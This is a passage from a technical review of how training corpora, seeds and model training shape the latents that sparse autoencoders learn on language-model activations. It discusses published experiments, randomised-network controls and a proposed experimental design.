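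The team then added synthetic text on the topic to the SAE's training corpus. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the latent that best predicted harmful prompts on the topic was afterwards much more specific to it. The researchers concluded that oversampling could guide an SAE towards safety-relevant latents without requiring a dictionary wide enough to contain everything.

This suggests that the corpus affects how finely a dictionary covers a topic, but we can't calculate an elasticity from it because the team didn't publish how many latents the topic had before and after, or how much synthetic text they added. They also reported no controls, such as an SAE trained with the same amount of synthetic text on another subject, or a second SAE trained on the original corpus with a new seed. With 34 million latents, a new seed alone could produce some specific latents that the first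 SAE lacked. The team asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

### Inuit and American articles

A small independent experiment did publish counts. The researcher searched Wikipedia for "inuit" and "american" to build two sets with the same number of articles, and shortened the American articles so that the sets were almost exactly the same length. He then joined the two sets to make a third, combined corpus. He trained one TopK SAE on each of the three corpora for each of two small models, DistilGPT2 and GPT-Neo-125M. All six SAEs had 3,072 latents.

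He described each latent by the 20 words with the highest average activation. For both models, "inuit" appeared in these lists fewer times for the combined corpus than for the Inuit corpus, but more times than for the American corpus. The combined corpus's counts for "america" also fell between those for the two separate corpora. When language models sorted the latents into broader subjects, the counts for the combined corpus again tended to fall between the other two.

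The researcher argued that if SAEs simply uncovered the model's features, one might expect the counts from the two corpora to add together. He saw the in-between counts as possible evidence that SAEs overfit their training text, although he said the training or labelling could also explain them.

The fixed width offers a simpler explanation. Inuit articles made up all of one corpus, half of another and little or none of the third. Any elasticity above 0 would put the combined SAE's count of Inuit latents between the other two. With an elasticity of 0.66, for example, the combined SAE would have 63% as many Inuit latents as the Inuit SAE. The counts could add up only if the combined SAE had room for both sets of latents. Dead latents normally can't learn, so the many dead latents in the DistilGPT2 SAEs probably weren't spare room. A fairer test would give the combined SAE 6,144 latents and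 check how many are alive.

He also computed each SAE's word lists on its own training text. Half of the combined text was about America, so American words could displace Inuit ones from a latent's top 20 even if the latent was the same. Scoring all the SAEs on one set of new articles would remove this bias and directly test for overfitting.

The corpora were also tiny. Each separate corpus contained only articles from a single Wikipedia search, and training made 200 passes over it. These corpora were probably smaller than the 5-million-token sets that Ghosh and colleagues found too small for most latents to be reproducible. The experiment also didn't compare dictionaries trained on the same text with different random seeds, so some of the differences in the counts could be due to chance.

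### Bias in the labels

The labels in the Wikipedia experiment also covered subjects inconsistently. GPT-3.5 named each latent from its top words, and GPT-4 grouped the names into broader subjects. The final list had a category for "inuit" but none for "american", although both were among the latents' top words.

The researcher suggested that the labelling models treated the majority group as the default. A latent for Inuit culture might get the label "Inuit culture", while one for American culture might get just "culture". This is plausible, but he couldn't check it because GPT-4 returned only the number of latents in each category, without listing them.

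The dictionary itself could also be part of the reason. *LangFIR* (2026) identifies language-specific latents in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B by when they fire, without a labelling model, and consistently finds fewer for English than for other languages. It suggests that the model's general concepts may be entangled with English, which would make English-specific latents harder for an SAE to isolate. American subjects might similarly have few latents of their own if the model treats them as the default.

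To reduce labeller bias, researchers can give the labelling model a fixed list of domains and have it assess one latent at a time, without revealing which SAE the latent came from. People can label a random sample of latents in the same way. In an informal comparison of two SAEs trained in different ways on mathematics textbooks, two raters scored 100 latents from each SAE as unrelated, loosely related or strongly related to mathematics, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Comparing the labels with firing rates on balanced text would also reveal latents that have a general label but fire mostly on American articles.

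### Varying the mixture

No published study seems to have raised a domain's share of the corpus in steps and counted the latents for that domain at each step. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs that represent rare and frequent concepts more evenly, but it aims to capture rare concepts rather than measure how the number of latents changes with a domain's share. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov vary the number of unique activations and how often training repeats them. They find that beyond a certain number of unique activations, repeating stored ones gives about the same reconstruction and interpretability as adding new ones.

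This matters for rare domains, where the easiest way to increase a domain's share of the text is to repeat documents. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same latents, so an experiment should compare repeated documents with new ones. It should also train each SAE from scratch. When another researcher fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on physics textbooks, its latents barely changed direction, and the passages that activated them most strongly stayed much the same. Elasticity measured by fine-tuning could therefore be close to 0 even if SAEs trained from scratch would differ greatly.

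Published dictionaries can't easily fill the gap. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training data of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as proprietary. Outsiders can count the medical latents in these SAEs, but they don't know how much of the training text was medical. A suitable experiment would train SAEs on corpora with, say, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% medical text, keeping the total number of tokens and the proportions among the other subjects the same. Training five seeds for each mixture and evaluating every SAE on the same balanced text could show whether the elasticity stays constant as the amount of medical text grows.

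## Tests that separate the model's contribution from the corpus's

Suppose an SAE trained on legal text has 300 latents with no counterpart in one trained on news. One possible explanation is selection, in which the corpus determines which of the model's own directions enter the dictionary. The model may use all 300 directions, but the news text may have activated them too rarely for the second SAE to learn them. Another is production, in which the corpus gives rise to latents that describe the text rather than the model. The 300 latents may describe patterns in legal writing that remain in the activations but play no part in what the model computes.

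*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, gives a simple example of how the data could produce latents. A model takes two numbers and treats them as independent, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. An SAE could learn a latent for each segment of the curve, although nothing in the model depends on the curve. Data on a different curve would give different latents for the same model.

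### Why the matched share can't decide

Suppose two dictionaries of 1,000 latents each have 300 in common. This 30% overlap could arise if the model uses 5,000 directions and each dictionary contains a different set of 1,000 of them. It could also arise if both dictionaries contain the same 300 model directions, and the other 700 latents in each represent patterns in its own training text.

It is tempting to ask instead what percentage of a dictionary comes from the corpus and what percentage from the model. This has no definite answer when the effect of one depends on the other. The invented table below gives the number of latents for an assistant's behaviour in four dictionaries:

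| | Web text | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 20 |
| Chat model | 20 | 80 |

Going from the base model on web text to the chat model on conversations adds 70 latents. If we change the corpus first, that adds 10 latents and changing the model then adds 60, so the corpus accounts for 14% of the increase. If we change the model first, the corpus accounts for 86%. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, but that is only a convention. The order matters because a latent of this kind needs both a model that represents the behaviour and text that evokes it.

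### SAEs trained on randomised networks

One control keeps the text the same but replaces the trained model with an untrained network. Any latents that still appear can't be evidence of learning.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) randomised a one-layer model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, then trained a dictionary on its activations. The dictionary had many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts like code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

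Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger version on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five variants of each:

- the trained model
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, matrix by matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
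- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, as a control that should perform at chance.

They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. A language model described each of 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether highlighted words in new passages fitted the description. In many settings, especially in the larger models, these interpretability scores were similar for the trained and randomised networks. The noise control scored near chance.

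Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the randomised ones with a simple measure of complexity, how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later latents are more abstract. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way, which suggests that their latents respond to one or a few tokens.

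#### Replies to the result

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the finding on how researchers evaluate SAEs and offered to bet that latents from random networks are much worse. Another noted that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, since "fires on this word" is enough to predict them, and that all three examples printed for the random network were of this kind. This commenter had also found a latent for position in the text and argued that a random network would not produce one. A third wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data, for the reasons in the Apollo post.

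The complexity measure supports the single-token explanation. Heap and colleagues argue only that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. This is a narrower claim than the thread's title suggests, since they don't argue that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Their experiments cover one model family and one corpus.

#### What this means for a corpus comparison

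We should expect single-token latents in a random network because it assigns each token a fixed random vector, and later layers largely preserve the pattern of which tokens occur. Heap and colleagues show why in a toy model. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ contains the sparse strengths, then multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same strengths but new directions.

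A random network's dictionary would therefore probably contain latents for brackets if the corpus were code, and a latent for "patients" if it were medical text. The dictionary would change with the corpus even though the network had learned neither subject. To find out how much of a corpus effect depends on the model's training, researchers would have to change the corpus for the random network as well as the trained one. Heap and colleagues used only one corpus, so they didn't test this.

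A trained network and a random one have unrelated activation spaces, so cosines between their decoder vectors are meaningless. Their latents have to be matched by when they fire on the same text. If a latent in the trained network has a counterpart in the random one, its firing pattern could come from the text alone. The trained model may still use that latent, since its predictions depend on the current word.

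Scores from one random network also say little about chance variation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test with $B$ randomised networks. If $T$ is a measure such as the average spread over tokens, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With one random network the smallest possible value is 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

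#### Geometry and partly random SAEs

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs that EleutherAI trained in the same way on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy, at the same ten layers. A ratio measuring how unevenly the decoder directions cover the space was within 0.7% of its minimum in the random copy and higher in the trained model at every layer. SAE training alone therefore doesn't create the unevenness. This result comes from only one pair of models. The ratio also describes a whole dictionary, so it can't be used to identify which latents come from the model.

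Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, another kept each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, and a third fixed the encoder. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probes on a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. A dictionary can thus do well on a coverage test even if training has hardly shaped its directions, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular latent is a unit of the model.

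### Moving SAEs from base to chat models

Another control keeps the SAE fixed and changes the model and text on which researchers evaluate it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, did this for six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a general corpus of pretraining text. They then measured the share of variance the SAEs failed to explain in three settings:

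| Model | Text | Increase in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | SlimPajama | (starting point) |
| Base | Conversations | about 5% |
| Chat | Conversations | a further 2–3% |

Changing the text caused a larger loss than changing the model. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with little loss in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If that is right, a model's training history can alter the apparent effect of a corpus.

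The table lacks a fourth setting, the chat model on SlimPajama. Without it, we can't tell whether the 2–3% penalty for changing the model applies in general or only on conversations, or whether the 5% would be the same for the chat model. The order of the steps matters here for the same reason as in the invented table above.

Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs directly on the chat models, using conversations as the training text. The transferred SAEs left about 9% more variance unexplained than these chat SAEs. Both the model and the text differ between the two sets of SAEs, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each. The chat SAEs were also trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, and more training might have widened the gap.

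The researchers interpret their results as "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones. To support this, they selected tokens on which the base and chat models' vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The SAE's error on the chat vector was 0.3–0.7 times the squared distance between the two vectors, so the SAE captured some of what had changed. Only 10–50% of the latents active on either vector were active on both. In a case study, latents from a base-model SAE also helped control whether the chat model refused requests.

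This is good evidence that a dictionary trained on one model can describe a closely related model, but weaker evidence for a fixed set of features, because dictionaries with few latents in common can reconstruct the same vectors. The low overlap in active latents also lacks a baseline, since any change of the same size to a vector might switch many latents on or off.

### Testing orphan latents on the other corpus

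Besides running controls on whole dictionaries, researchers can use text from corpus B to test a single orphan latent $j$ from an SAE trained on corpus A.

A plausible description of a latent is not enough to separate the model's contribution from the corpus's. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents appearing in only one of nine SAEs are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its assigned counterpart in another SAE was only 0.10.

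#### Does it fire, and does it improve the reconstruction?

If the latent almost never fires on text from B, the second SAE had little chance to learn it. If it fires often, the next step is to check whether the other dictionary already covers the same information. Let $e = x - \hat{x}_B$ be the error left by the SAE trained on B, and $h_j$ and $d_j$ the orphan's strength and unit-length direction. Adding the orphan with the best constant scale reduces the average squared error by

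$$G_j = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[h_j\, e \cdot d_j]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}$$

provided that the expectation in the numerator is positive. Dividing $G_j$ by the orphan's energy $\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]$ makes it easier to read. If the B dictionary misses the orphan's contribution completely, and the rest of the error is unrelated, the result is 1. If it already captures 90% of the contribution, the result is 0.01.

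Every SAE leaves some error, so even a redundant latent may reduce it slightly. A fair comparison repeats the calculation on the same text with a second SAE trained on A.

#### Does removing it change the output?

To test whether the model uses the latent, one removes it in the same way as when measuring causal similarity, but measures only how much the next-token probabilities change. One then compares this with the change from removing a random vector of the same length, drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

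Testing a latent's effects on the output adds information from later layers, which SAE training doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues explain that if those effects make sense, that must therefore be a property of the model. They found, for example, that a latent active on DNA sequences raised the probability of strings such as "AGT" and that removing it worsened the prediction of the letters that followed. An effect that fits what the latent responds to is better evidence than a large effect alone.

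The table gives the likely reading for each pattern. When the latent hardly fires on B, the last two tests need text from A.

| Fires on B? | Covered by B's dictionary? | Removal changes output? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | No | Yes | Selection, because B had too little relevant text |
| Often | No | Yes | Selection, perhaps because B's dictionary lacked room, or a seed effect |
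| Often | Yes | Yes | B's latents divide the same information differently |
| Either | No | No | Possible production |
| Either | Yes | No | A redundant or minor latent |

#### What removal can't settle

A latent can affect the output without being one of the model's own units. The Apollo post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a model that represents red and blue squares and circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE needs two active latents per object if it learns colours and shapes, but only one if it learns combinations such as "red square". It therefore learns the combinations, which are sparser, and removing "red square" would still change the output. Some commenters on the post think this matters little as long as people can understand the latents. Apollo's researchers reply that finding the model's own decomposition is the whole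 task.

A lack of effect isn't conclusive either, because other latents may carry the same information, or the effect may appear only on text that the test left out. Orphans from a same-corpus comparison should go through the same tests, because the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied also had weak individual effects. The results would suggest production only if ineffective latents were more common among the cross-corpus orphans than among the same-corpus ones.

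Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret latents from weights alone and check the results by removing latents. This lets them study what a latent does without choosing passages to interpret it from. The method still depends on text, though less, because the latents come from an SAE trained on some corpus.

### A complete design

One experiment would combine the controls by using a small open model, a version of that model trained further on code, and two plentiful corpora, web pages and code.

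1. Draw five separate samples of 500 million tokens from each corpus, and set aside other documents for evaluation. Use the same sequence length and treat first tokens the same way throughout.
2. Train one SAE on each sample for each model, which gives 20 SAEs. Give each its own initial weights, and keep the site, width, sparsity and number of training steps the same.
3. Train ten more SAEs on a randomised copy of the first model, five on each corpus.
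4. Run all 30 on a common evaluation text with equal parts web pages, code and a third source, and report results for each part separately.
5. Match latents by activation, using one-to-one pairs and a fixed threshold. Within each model, repeat the matching with decoder cosines.
6. Label each latent's domain on the common text, and test a fixed list of concepts.
7. Apply the orphan tests to a random sample of unmatched latents from both cross-corpus and same-corpus pairs.

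The compute required is manageable. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, training 30 SAEs would take about 360 GPU-hours, and a smaller model would require fewer.

Each question has its own comparison:

- Two SAEs with the same model and corpus give the seed baseline for that combination.
- Two corpora with one model give the effect of the corpus for that model, after correction for the baseline.
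- Two models with one corpus give the effect of the further training when the text is fixed.
- Two corpora with the randomised copy give the effect of the text when nothing has been learned.

To test whether the effects of model and corpus depend on each other, let $Y_{mc}$ be the average number of code latents for model $m$ and corpus $c$, where 1 stands for the general model or web pages and 2 for the code model or code. The interaction is

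$$I = Y_{22} - Y_{21} - Y_{12} + Y_{11}$$

If the count varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, five runs per combination give $I$ a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{5}$, or about $0.9\sigma$. An interaction therefore has to be nearly $2\sigma$ before the experiment can detect it reliably. This run-to-run variation is in addition to the document-sampling error that Suvorikova and colleagues calculate.

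| Outcome | Reading |
|---|---|
| Cross-corpus shares are close to the seed baselines | The corpus has little effect on the latents that are stable enough to compare |
| Shares fall well below the baselines in the trained models, but not in the randomised copy | The corpus effect depends on something the models have learned |
| Shares fall equally in all three networks | The statistics of the text could explain the change, and the orphan tests have to decide |
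| Changing the corpus lowers the share more than changing the model | The corpus matters more than this particular further training, which may be a small change |
| $I$ is clearly different from zero | A percentage split between model and corpus would be misleading |
| Cross-corpus orphans affect the output more than same-corpus orphans | Selection explains many of the differences |
| Cross-corpus orphans add to the reconstruction but affect the output less than same-corpus orphans | Some latents may describe only the text |

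No published study seems to have run all of this. The closest are Kissane and colleagues' refusal test, which crossed two models with two corpora but did not repeat training with different seeds, and Galichin and colleagues' transfer experiment.

### A fixed inventory or a corpus-relative decomposition

The tests bear on a wider disagreement about what SAEs find. Peng and colleagues' theory of atoms assumes that each dictionary recovers part of a fixed inventory of features. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a stronger version of this view, in which each feature is a direction with a specific function and any mechanism in the model can be usefully broken down into such directions. Its author doubts this stronger version.

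The fixed-inventory view can explain low matched shares. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions whose frequencies varied widely. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the directions and the other three SAE designs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So if a model has a fixed inventory of features but different ones are common in each corpus, the resulting dictionaries would have many orphans.

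But when all the directions were equally common, one design explained about 67% of the variance while recovering only 3 of the 3,200 directions, whereas TopK recovered nearly all of them. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well with a dictionary that contains almost none of the true directions, even where these exist.

The view that SAEs give a useful but relative decomposition explains this more easily. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and see the task as finding useful categories that can be divided into smaller ones. Their evidence comes from changing the seed, but changing the corpus is another reason for the categories to differ. On this view, a catalogue can still help people predict and control a model, at least on text similar to the SAE's training text.

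Bricken and colleagues found a close counterpart of their DNA latent in a second model, with a correlation of 0.92. They took such cases as a sign that features exist beyond individual models, but remained agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features. If both models and their SAEs learn from the same text, however, that text could also explain why the latents are similar. The latents' effects on output are stronger evidence of the model's contribution, because they show that models use many of these directions. They don't show that the directions form a single complete list.

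Pooling dictionaries from more and more corpora would test the two views more directly. If the inventory is fixed, the number of distinct latents that affect the output should eventually level off, but if the decomposition depends on the corpus, new ones could keep appearing. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled distinct latents from different seeds to build more stable SAEs without losing explained variance. Doing the same across corpora would require first pooling several seeds for each corpus, because differences between seeds could otherwise be mistaken for new features.
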